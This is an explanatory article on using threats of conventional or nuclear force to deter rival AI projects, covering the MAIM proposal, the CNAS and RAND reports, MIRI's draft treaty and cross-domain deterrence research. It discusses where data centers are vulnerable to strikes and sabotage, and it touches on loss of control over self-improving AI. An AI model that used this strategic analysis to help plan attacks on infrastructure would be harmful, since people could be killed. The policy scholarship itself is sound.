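# Deterring AI Development with Nuclear or Conventional Force

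## What does it mean to deter AI development with military force?

Deterring AI development with military force means threatening to attack a country, or something it values, so that it does not build very powerful AI. The threatened attack may be conventional (with bombs, missiles or drones) or nuclear. Most of the ideas come from the study of nuclear deterrence, which developed after 1945 to work out how to prevent nuclear war. A few writers have since applied them to AI.

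A state might threaten force against a rival's AI project because it fears what the rival could do with the finished AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds them at nearly all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some people believe the first country to reach AGI could dominate the world. One worry is that very capable AI could find an adversary's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defense, leaving the adversary unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper cites for the opposing view, thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even against superintelligence. If a state expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that others could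 no longer resist militarily, it has a reason to stop the project while it still can. It has another reason if it thinks the rival may lose control of its own AI, since the harm would not stay within the rival's borders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives both reasons for what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

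### The vocabulary of threats

Most of the terms go back to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) explains them for military officers, who often find them hard to grasp.

Deterrence is persuading someone not to act by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. A sign advertising a burglar alarm, for example, is meant to deter burglars. Compellence is using threats to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing, as when President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats in 1956 to make Britain, France and Israel halt their operations against Egypt. Both are forms of coercion, because the target can still refuse and take the consequences. Brute force, such as using an army to occupy a province, does not depend on the target's decision.

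A state can deter an act by threatening to inflict pain in response, which is called deterrence by punishment. For example, a government might warn that it will bomb a country's ports if that country invades its ally. A state can also threaten to make the act fail, which is called deterrence by denial. NATO exercises its ground forces in Europe so that Russian commanders will expect an attack to be defeated.

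Credibility is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry out the threat. Schelling gives the standard example in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France.

In military usage, a domain is an arena in which armed forces operate. Mallory's *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence* lists five (air, land, sea, space and cyberspace), so a government that answers a cyberattack with an air raid crosses from one domain to another. The word can also be used more loosely for any kind of activity. A threat to bomb somebody for running a computation is cross-domain in this looser sense.

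Mallory also distinguishes prevention from preemption. A preemptive attack is meant to stop a strike that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack removes a capability before it becomes a threat. Bombing an unfinished AI project would nearly always be preventive.

### What an AI project is made of

A company or government produces an AI model through a training run, in which many thousands of specialized chips process huge amounts of data, often for months, to adjust the model's internal numbers. These numbers, called weights, are the product, and they are stored as computer files. Everything else in the project (chips, the buildings that house them, electricity, staff) exists to make the weights or to run the model afterwards.

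The largest AI data center tracked by the research group Epoch AI is a site in New Carlisle that Amazon operates for the AI developer Anthropic. It can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Such sites cost tens of billions of dollars, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes, and the quickest go from empty land to operation in under two years. By late May 2026, the site with the most computing power had the equivalent of roughly 760,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

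Military strikes have already hit data centers. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, and in October Ukrainian drones knocked out three belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. Connor Martin describes both attacks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026). He observes that data centers are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are slow and expensive to build. Yandex's supercomputers also ran on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily buy again. These targets were small by the standards of the leading AI developers. Russia's largest data center, at Kaluga, has a capacity of 63 megawatts according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, about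 a sixteenth of New Carlisle's. The targets also belonged to countries already at war, so the strikes show that data centers are vulnerable but give little evidence about whether a country would attack those of a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the owner could not protect the site, at least for now, because no defense can stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data center above ground. They say building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Power stations and transmission lines are just as exposed. Hitting them stops the chips without destroying them, so the delay lasts only until the owner restores power. An attacker could also strike the factories that make advanced chips, many of them in Taiwan, but this would deprive everyone's AI projects of chips, including its own.

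Force is much less effective against staff and weights. An attacker can kill researchers, but the survivors keep their knowledge and can work elsewhere. Weights survive wherever somebody has kept a copy. After the Iranian strikes, Amazon could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites, but most customers resumed operations in other regions using backups or data they could still access. Bombing a data center can therefore prevent future computation, but it does not erase results already copied to another building.

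Developers also spread their work across sites. Epoch AI's table lists Anthropic as a user of six, and a single site may run many jobs at once, so destroying one building may not end any particular project. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread across many locations will eventually make very large data centers unnecessary for advancing AI. If they are right, the sites that look like good targets in 2026 will not remain so.

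### The target's calculation

Suppose a government is deciding whether to go ahead with an AI project that a rival has threatened to punish. Let *B* be the gain it expects from going ahead, *C* the cost of the punishment, and *p* the chance, as it sees things, that the punishment will come. It holds back if

*p* × *C* > *B*.

Suppose the target's leaders value the gain at 40, in whatever units they use, and the loss from punishment, *C*, at 1,000. If they believe the chance of punishment is exactly 4%, the expected loss equals the gain, because 0.04 × 1,000 = 40. Any higher believed chance is enough to deter them. If *C* were 100, they would have to believe the chance was above 40%. Nuclear threats are attractive because *C* is so large that the target needs to believe in the threat only a little.

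Whether a threat deters depends as much on *B*, the target's expected gain from AI, as on the punishment. Leaders who think advanced AI would bring moderately faster economic growth might put *B* at 40. Leaders who think it would settle who rules the world might put *B* at 400, and then the same punishment of 1,000 deters them only if they think it is more than 40% likely to be carried out. If *B* exceeds 1,000, this punishment won't deter even a target that is certain it will be carried out. So if a state threatens force because it believes AI would give its rival a decisive advantage, the rival will be harder to deter if it shares that belief.

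The simple inequality assumes that the target keeps its gain even when it suffers the punishment. That is right for a reprisal somewhere else, but a strike that wrecks the project takes the gain away too. The target then collects *B* only if no strike comes, and it holds back if *p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *C*).

With 40 and 1,000, the threshold barely moves, to about 3.8%. If a strike would destroy the project and do nothing else, *C* is just the money sunk in it. Setting that at 10 raises the threshold to 40/50, or 80%. So to deter, a threat to destroy only the project must be far more credible than a threat of devastation. In *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, a RAND Corporation paper, Vick (1983) does a similar calculation for a military attacker who stands to gain 10 if nobody retaliates and lose 10 if somebody does, and gets a threshold of 50%.

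Vick acknowledges that the numbers in such calculations are arbitrary, and he sees little evidence that leaders reason this way. His more serious objection is that people treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. They board airplanes, for example, even though they know they might die and would put an enormous negative value on dying. In the formula, if *C* is close to infinite, any chance above zero deters, so the threat hardly needs to be credible. But a government that regards a 5% chance as negligible will go ahead with its project anyway, which removes much of the advantage that a huge *C* seemed to offer.

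The inequality also treats holding back as worth zero, although a side that holds back might see a rival build the same AI, or be bombed anyway. Schelling argues that every threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other side believes that stopping will keep it safe. Strictly, *p* is therefore how much going ahead raises the chance of punishment. How large that increase looks depends on how much carrying out the threat would hurt the side making it.

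### Which threat, against which act

Deterring AI development with military force can mean making any of several different threats against any of several different acts. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, separates deterring the development of a powerful AI system from deterring particular uses of one, and expects development to be harder to deter. A government will struggle to state a clear threat if it cannot say what the future system would look like or which signs would show that a rival was close to it. In the table, training means producing the model, deployment means putting it to use, and hostile use means attacking someone with it.

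| Means | Training | Deployment | Hostile use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional strike on the project | Destroy the data center or its power supply before the model is finished. Denial. | Destroy the computers that run the model. Weaker denial, since copies of the weights may run elsewhere. | Destroy the computers behind the attack. Denial, and close to ordinary self-defense. |
| Conventional retaliation elsewhere | Bomb a naval base because a training run has begun. Punishment for an act that has hurt nobody yet. | Bomb the same base because the model is in service. Punishment, again before any injury. | Answer the attack much as a state would answer any other. Punishment. |
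| Nuclear use | Answer a computation with a nuclear weapon. The widest gap between act and response. | Answer a product launch or a military rollout with a nuclear weapon. Nearly as wide. | Answer a devastating attack with a nuclear weapon. Closest to familiar nuclear deterrence. |

Bombing a data center is mainly denial, because it works by leaving the rival without the model. It also punishes, since the owner loses tens of billions of dollars and people may die, but a rival that could rebuild at once or finish the training run elsewhere would have little reason to give up. Bombing a refinery or a naval base in reply is punishment, because it leaves the project running and is meant to make continuing too painful. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal includes both in its ladder of possible actions, which runs from espionage and hidden sabotage to strikes on data centers and power plants, and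 finally to threats against assets unrelated to AI. A nuclear weapon could serve either purpose, depending on its target.

Mallory generally advises defenders to prefer denial where it is feasible, because it gives them some control over the outcome, while punishment requires constant pressure on the other side's will. Denial is harder with AI because of the copied weights and scattered sites described above, which force the defender to keep finding and striking the project wherever it moves. A defender can instead threaten punishment against anything the rival values and cannot hide, and every state has many such targets.

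### Threats against a project already running

The discussion so far has assumed that the target is still deciding whether to begin. The big AI projects are already under way, so a government that issued a threat now would be telling its rival to stop. Schelling notes that deterring someone from continuing what he is already doing has "some of the character of a compellent threat", and he and Biddle both explain why compellence tends to be harder than deterrence.

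Much of the difficulty is timing. A state that deters can make its threat and wait, since the next move belongs to the other side, but if it waits while a training run is under way, the run finishes. So it has to set a deadline that gives the rival enough time to comply but falls before the model is done, and be ready to act when the deadline passes. It also has to say how much the rival must stop. For spy flights over a state's territory, the obvious answer is "none at all", but Schelling points out that even this is ambiguous for activities that are complex, ill defined and hard to observe. AI research looks much more like those activities than like spy flights. The demand could be to abandon one training run, or to dismantle the chips and send the researchers home. It is also unclear what would protect the rival from further demands once it had given way.

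Shutting down a famous national project under threat is also more humiliating than never starting one, because the government submits publicly and can no longer claim it never wanted the project. Biddle reports that the political scientist Alexander Downes concluded from five empirical studies that compellence succeeds only about 35% of the time. There is no comparable figure for deterrence, because when nothing happens nobody can be sure that the threat was the reason. The 35% figure therefore shows that compellence often fails, but not how much more often it fails than deterrence.

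A threatener can try to avoid the problem by drawing its line ahead of the rival's work, for example by forbidding any training run ten times larger than the largest so far. If both sides can tell when somebody has crossed the line, the threat is a deterrent again, because the forbidden act has not yet happened. Without such a line, nuclear weapons are especially awkward to use. Schelling observes that a tripwire can threaten damage out of proportion to what it protects, because if the threat works the explosion never comes. Threatening to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is much less convincing. The target may not believe the threat until the bomb is in the air, when it is too late to prevent the damage.

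## Who has proposed using force, or the threat of it, to stop an AI project?

Proposals to use force against AI projects come mostly from American researchers and think tanks. In December 2025, the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2025) observed that ideas for dealing with AGI ranged from a "Manhattan Project" to build it to military preemption to stop anyone from building it. Among the writers who discuss preemption, some predict that states will attack each other's data centers, others recommend preparing to do so, and one group has drafted rules for when a state may attack. Readers can easily mistake the predictions for recommendations, partly because the best-known authors make both.

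### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the MAIM proposal in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja answered the proposal's critics and restated its reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

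Hendrycks and Khoja start from what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. American and Chinese AI may be only months apart, but a country that fully automated its research might reach superintelligence before the other caught up. It could then set its AI scientists to designing weapons, perhaps including some that would defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises of restraint would not help, since Russia, for example, would not believe an American assurance that the AI was for peaceful purposes. A recursion also makes losing control more likely, because people would oversee very little of it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the country's allies to be alarmed.

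Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that states will want to disrupt a rival's recursion, and think states are able to. Besides the exposed data centers, they point to lax security at most AI companies and to advanced chip supply chains, which a powerful state could block for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses only by spending time and money that it needs to stay competitive. MAIM's actions, which escalate from espionage to bombing, exploit these weaknesses.

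The paper's summary describes the threat differently in different versions. In one, states that fear for their security "may threaten to sabotage" destabilizing AI projects as a deterrent. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), another version of the paper, says they "may preventively sabotage" competing projects. A state that makes a threat hopes never to carry it out, while preventive sabotage uses force instead of persuasion. MAIM includes both, on the expectation that small acts of sabotage will make the threat of larger ones believable.

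Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads the original paper as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals, by cyberattack or even by bombing. That is a fair reading of half of it. Hendrycks and Khoja do think that rational states will come into conflict over superintelligence unless they cooperate, whether or not anybody adopts MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's work. Their recommendation is to make this conflict more orderly, and most of it concerns communication:

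- Governments should agree on a ladder of escalation, so that each side knows which kind of sabotage is mild and which is severe.
- They should keep discussing which AI work they would find intolerable, and connect their threats to especially risky work such as a recursion.
- They should avoid hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.
- They should let each other verify what is going on, for example by tracking where chips are and by using AI to help inspect data centers.

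Hendrycks and colleagues also advised building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

The name MAIM invites comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel a teaching device and say that the structures "differ significantly". MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a state destroys a rival's AI project before the rival has attacked anybody. Their own analogy is American action against Iran's nuclear program. They therefore argue that critics who ask whether MAIM has the equivalent of a secure second-strike capability are applying the wrong test. MAIM also needs to hold off superintelligence only for some years, until states can build something more stable, whereas MAD has had to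 work for most of a century.

MAIM could lead to nuclear war, because the states most likely to sabotage each other's AI projects have nuclear weapons and the most severe steps on its escalation ladder include physical attacks on their territory. But it does not propose using nuclear weapons in response to a training run.

The RAND Corporation's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to reach a prediction similar to MAIM's. It models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly although both would be better off cooperating. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country then does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does (4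 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both choose it and get 1 each. In the RAND model, too, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the players settle on mutual sabotage.

The result depends on sabotage having few bad consequences for the saboteur. If the victim's retaliation reduced a lone saboteur's payoff from 4 to 2, the saboteur would do worse than the 3 it could get by leaving the other side alone, and peaceful coexistence would become stable. The original payoffs may apply to hidden tampering, but they almost certainly don't apply to an air raid on a nuclear-armed country. The RAND paper also covers more complicated versions of the game, with repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes.

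### The authors' defense

The most damaging criticism of MAIM is that the threat is too weak. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in or defies the threat and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, made a similar objection. Under the earlier formula, a threat to wreck a project deters the target only if it thinks the chance of sabotage exceeds *B* / (*B* + *C*). On the critics' view, *C*, the loss beyond the project's expected gains, is close to zero, so the threshold is close to 100% and even near-certain sabotage would not deter it.

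Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which leaves less for research. If other states reserve their severest threats for the riskiest methods, the rival also has a reason to choose safer ones. If it ignores every warning and hardens its sites, the other states will know that its intentions are hostile and could consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps".

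This is a reasonable case for slowing a rival down. But Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say they don't believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it anticipated this response. For that to be true, the state must expect to lose much more than the project, and sabotage alone does not threaten that much. The additional loss would have to come from the unspecified next steps, or from the ladder's top rung, where states threaten assets unrelated to AI. MAIM centers on sabotage, but its ability to deter a determined government seems to depend on the possibility of this further escalation.

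Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that the victim of secret sabotage might not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, since the risk of sabotage discourages a developer whoever is behind it. That is true of the general risk, but they also want each act of sabotage to communicate rising discomfort, which it can't do if the owner can't tell it from a software bug.

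Their advice against hardening data centers has a similar problem, because governments have ordinary reasons to protect them. After the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf, an owner might bury the next one to protect it from drones rather than to pursue world domination. A rival that treated the construction as proof of hostile intent could easily be wrong.

Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive act, that other states could consider it an act of war, and that sabotage in response would be self-defense. They concede that few people see AI development this way yet, but expect opinion to change as security officials understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument assumes that the project is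 a bid for dominance. A government that wants better medicine and faster growth may run a very similar project, and critics doubt that states could use MAIM's red lines to tell the two apart.

Most of those critics share the fear of a race. For instance, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make itself resilient to whatever AI a rival builds instead of trying to hold the rival back.

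### The CNAS report and its headlines

In August 2026 CNAS published a report by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) makes no forecast of whether or when AGI will arrive. Stokes supposes that it is imminent or already exists, and asks what the United States and China would do in four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
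2. One of them is on the cusp of it.
3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

He warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart, since AGI might emerge gradually or without outsiders noticing. He also doubts that building AGI first would automatically bring dominance. A country would still have to turn its AGI into wealth or military power at a tolerable cost, and it might fail. If he is right, a country that is behind has less reason to panic than the case for MAIM implies, and more time to find an answer short of war.

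Stokes considers force as an option for a country that has fallen behind. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes him as writing that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also writes that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions". The French site Developpez.com reports in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* that he regards bombing as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. American planners would have to choose the sites and the weapons while weighing the risk of a general war with China.

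Another option is to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI, which Stokes thinks the United States could justify by pointing to China's own alleged thefts of American technology. He thinks this would be difficult in practice because for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organized to collect technological secrets.

The report ends with nine recommendations to American policymakers. The one closest to force is to run a scenario exercise that rehearses when and how the United States would intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Others are to open diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies, to track the inputs that AGI would need, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes added that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need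 to justify extreme measures. He compared this to an earlier generation of officials learning how nuclear weapons worked and then using that science to work out policy.

Stokes was therefore recommending that the government study strikes and prepare for the decision, which falls well short of recommending strikes. Much of the coverage missed this difference. Collins (2026) attributed a call for strikes to Stokes in the TechRadar headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), classed the report itself as a possible hazard. Wilkins's headline, with its "time to consider", was closer. In contrast, the think tank's own newsletter (CNAS, 2026) presented the report as a study of how AGI would affect competition between the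 two countries. Both descriptions are incomplete. Preventive strikes are among the measures that Stokes wants the government to consider if China comes close to AGI, and rehearsing the decision to attack would bring the government closer to being able to make it.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, objected to strikes on data centers in the South China Morning Post, warning that they would risk "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". He thought it the height of recklessness to attack data centers over how somebody might use them in the future. His objection applies to any preventive attack, but it is especially strong for AI because the same data center can be used to train a dangerous model one month and run an online shop the next.

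Chinese media treated the report as a plan to attack. 中华网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), published on the military channel of a large web portal, has a title that means roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centers". The quoted words closely match Hartung's. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), from a Shanghai news service, reported comments by Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute under a headline that attributed such talk to American anxiety. Neither outlet speaks for the Chinese government, so their coverage is poor evidence of how it would respond to an official threat. But the coverage shows how easily a proposal for an exercise can become a proposal for war by the time it reaches the other side. This matters for MAIM, which relies on rivals reading each other's signals correctly.

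Stokes's phases also apply to both countries. The United States was months ahead when he wrote, so it could well be the country on the cusp of AGI, with China as the laggard. Any argument that would justify the Pentagon bombing a site in China in that situation would also justify China bombing one in Indiana.

### An agreement backed by force

MIRI proposes that states first agree to ban dangerous AI work, then use force against anyone who does it anyway. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In November 2025, four MIRI researchers, including Abecassis, published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and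 forbid research that leads toward superintelligence.

The draft agreement bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The largest site would reach that limit in about an hour if each of its roughly 760,000 H100 equivalents performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate in training. The agreement would therefore require the leading developers to stop work they are already doing, and any country that refused to join would face a compellent threat.

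The draft allows any member state to use force, in what it calls protective actions, if it has credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence or is about to start. The target may be another member, a country that never joined, or a private group. Except in an emergency, the member must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. It may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military action. It has to explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the agreement's governing council reviews the action afterwards.

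Of all these proposals, MIRI's draft comes closest to recommending force outright, since it would authorize attacks in advance. It also places more conditions on them than MAIM does. A target that had signed would know which rule it had broken and would have agreed to the penalty, which removes some of the ambiguity in MAIM. But a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement would have agreed to nothing, and would probably regard a protective action as an ordinary air raid. Sanctions also often take years to work, while a training run takes months, so a worried member could nearly always invoke the emergency exception by claiming that it had no time for sanctions.

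Hendrycks and Khoja hope to reach a similar outcome, but they would start with the threat of sabotage. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect violations and stop them. They think the threat would give states a reason to accept inspections and would later enforce whatever the states agree to.

### Official threats

None of these authors was speaking for a government. A branch of one government has reportedly threatened an AI data center, but its aim was to deter an air raid. In April 2026, during Iran's conflict with the United States, The Washington Times (2026) reported that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had threatened to attack Stargate, an AI data center in the United Arab Emirates, if the United States bombed the Iranian power grid. The data center was a valuable target, and the Guards made no demand about how anyone used its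 computers.

It seems likely that no government had publicly threatened force over AI development itself by September 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja had good reason to cite any such threat they knew of, but they cited only related cases, such as remarks by American generals about answering a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A year later, Stokes was still urging American agencies to begin working out what they would need to know. A government may have given a private warning that outsiders never heard about.

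In public, Washington and Beijing were moving toward talks. Their leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion. Chinese scholars have also pressed for talks. CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, argues that no country can manage the most serious AI risks alone and that AI safety should be an important subject whenever senior officials from the two countries meet.

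Some American analysts want to use a threat to protect data centers rather than endanger them. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, urges the government to declare that it will view an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. The government need not specify which companies, since some ambiguity may be useful. If Washington adopted that policy, a country that bombed an American AI project could not assume that the United States would treat the attack as only a private company's loss.

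## What happens when a threat in one domain is meant to deter an act in another?

A government that threatens to bomb a data center because of a training run is threatening violence over a nonviolent act. American officials faced a similar problem in the late 2000s, when they began to worry about attacks on satellites and computer networks. In 2007 China destroyed a satellite in a weapons test, leaving a large cloud of debris in orbit, and Russian attackers overloaded computer networks in Estonia. The United States had little to gain from responding in kind. Shooting down a satellite would create more debris, which could hit American satellites, and the American economy depends more on computer networks than the economies of adversaries such as North Korea do.

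Officials therefore looked for other kinds of reply. *Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2019), a volume edited by the political scientists Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke, dates the concept to the end of George W. Bush's presidency. In 2010 the Pentagon gave a group of scholars and industry experts classified briefings on the subject, as Lindsay and Gartzke recount in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2016). The group asked how to deter an attacker nobody could identify, and whether anyone would believe a threat of military retaliation for hacking that might turn out to be only a nuisance. Its members also worried that, with no history of such exchanges to guide them, one side's attempt to calm a crisis might provoke a preemptive attack. In 2011 the White House reserved the right to answer cyberattacks with "all necessary means", including military ones.

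Cross-domain deterrence is a new name for an old practice. Sparta tried to deter Athens with its army while Athens tried to deter Sparta with its navy, and for centuries the Royal Navy discouraged continental armies from invading Britain. Lonergan notes that Russia treats deterrence as a continuum across domains, so the question that puzzles Americans may seem odd to Russians. Lindsay and Gartzke accept that the practice is ancient. They regard the standard Cold War case, using nuclear weapons to prevent nuclear war, as a special case in which the threat and the act it was meant to deter happened to be of the same kind. They want to explain why a state chooses one means over another, and what disadvantages that choice brings.

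### Different means, different messages

Lindsay and Gartzke begin their answer with the example of a duel. Different ways of settling a quarrel suit different aims, and an opponent can learn something from the choice. Rivals who choose pistols must be very serious, because one of them may well die. Rivals who choose rapiers might agree to stop at first blood. A man who cares more about safety than honor could skip the fight and sabotage his opponent's pistol.

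Lindsay and Gartzke (2020), in *Politics by many other means*, compare six kinds of military capability by how well each makes threats believable, wins fights, and keeps down the cost and risk of military operations.

| Capability | Making threats believable | Winning a fight | Saving cost and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land forces | Strong | Depends | Weak |
| Naval forces | Depends | Strong | Depends |
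| Air forces | Weak | Strong | Depends |
| Nuclear missiles | Strong | Depends | Weak |
| Space systems | Depends | Strong | Strong |
| Cyber operations | Weak | Depends | Strong |

The same features often explain both the strengths and the weaknesses of a type of force. An army in the field is slow, expensive and hard to hide, so an adversary can see that its owner is serious. Aircraft fight well because they can go anywhere quickly, but they can also leave quickly, so sending them is a weak sign of commitment to stay. Hackers depend on secrecy. If they reveal how they would get into a system to make a threat believable, the victim can close the hole. In their 2024 book *Elements of Deterrence*, Gartzke and Lindsay conclude more generally that in deterrence "all good things do not go together".

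Everyone understands what nuclear weapons do, and a state with a secure arsenal can advertise it openly without weakening it. But using them against another nuclear power is so dangerous that Lindsay and Gartzke think the threat is believable only when the threatener's most vital interests are at stake. During the Cold War, the United States dealt with this problem partly by stationing troops in Europe, where a Soviet attack would have killed them and made it hard for Washington to stay out.

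Troops stationed abroad as a tripwire have no obvious equivalent for AI. No government can station troops in a rival's data center so that their deaths will commit it to respond, and a training run can finish without anyone being killed. A nuclear threat would have to rest on the claim that the rival's project endangers the survival of the government making it, and the rival would have to believe that this government thinks the claim is true.

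The comparison also shows why it is hard to send a clear warning through hidden sabotage, on MAIM's lower rungs, since the victim may mistake it for a software bug. A state could remove the doubt by announcing that it has access to a rival's training cluster, but it would then probably lose that access. Open bombing would be an unmistakable warning, but it gives up the secrecy that made sabotage relatively safe. Someone designing such a ladder therefore can't assume that moving up a rung only makes the same warning clearer.

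### Should only the effects count?

Farrell and Glaser (2018) begin from an effects-based logic, on which a government should decide how to deter and how to fight by looking at what an attack does, whatever the means. If an attacker floods a valley and kills a thousand people, it seems strange for the victim's response to depend on whether he bombed the dam or hacked the controls and opened the gates. They conclude that the United States should answer cyberattacks with conventional ones under a variety of conditions. Judging attacks by their effects also has a practical advantage, since an attacker can't get a milder punishment by inventing a new weapon.

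Farrell and Glaser combine effects with norms and with what they call saliencies, the dividing lines that people on both sides find natural. The United States chose a target with a natural connection to the offense in 1993, when it fired cruise missiles at the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service after concluding that the service had plotted to kill former President George H. W. Bush. Striking another ministry might have hurt the Iraqi government as much, but the reason would have been less obvious. By the same reasoning, bombing a data center over a training run has an obvious connection to the offense that bombing a naval base lacks.

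On the strict effects view, a state that wants to deter an AI project mainly has to convince others that the project would do enough harm to justify the response. If means matter too, the state must also overcome a reluctance to respond to a computing project with explosives. Researchers can test for this reluctance by varying only the weapon while keeping the damage the same.

### What people say they would support

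Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labor market. Each person read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. The researchers varied whether the attackers used hacking, airstrikes or nuclear weapons, and how bad the consequences were. They published the full study in 2019 and gave the main figures in an article for the political science site Good Authority. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents would retaliate with airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear.

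The three figures would be about equal if only effects mattered, so the strict version of that view looks wrong, at least for the American public. But 42% is a lot of people willing to bomb another country over hacking, and other studies find that people respond strongly to damage. Kreps and Das's *Warring from the virtual to the real* found that American casualties sharply raised support for airstrikes after a cyberattack. In an experiment by Leal and Musgrave, described in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), people also chose harsher retaliation as the harm grew. Surprisingly, they thought billions of dollars in economic damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths. The attackers' reasons and choice of target (a business, a hospital or the military) mattered less.

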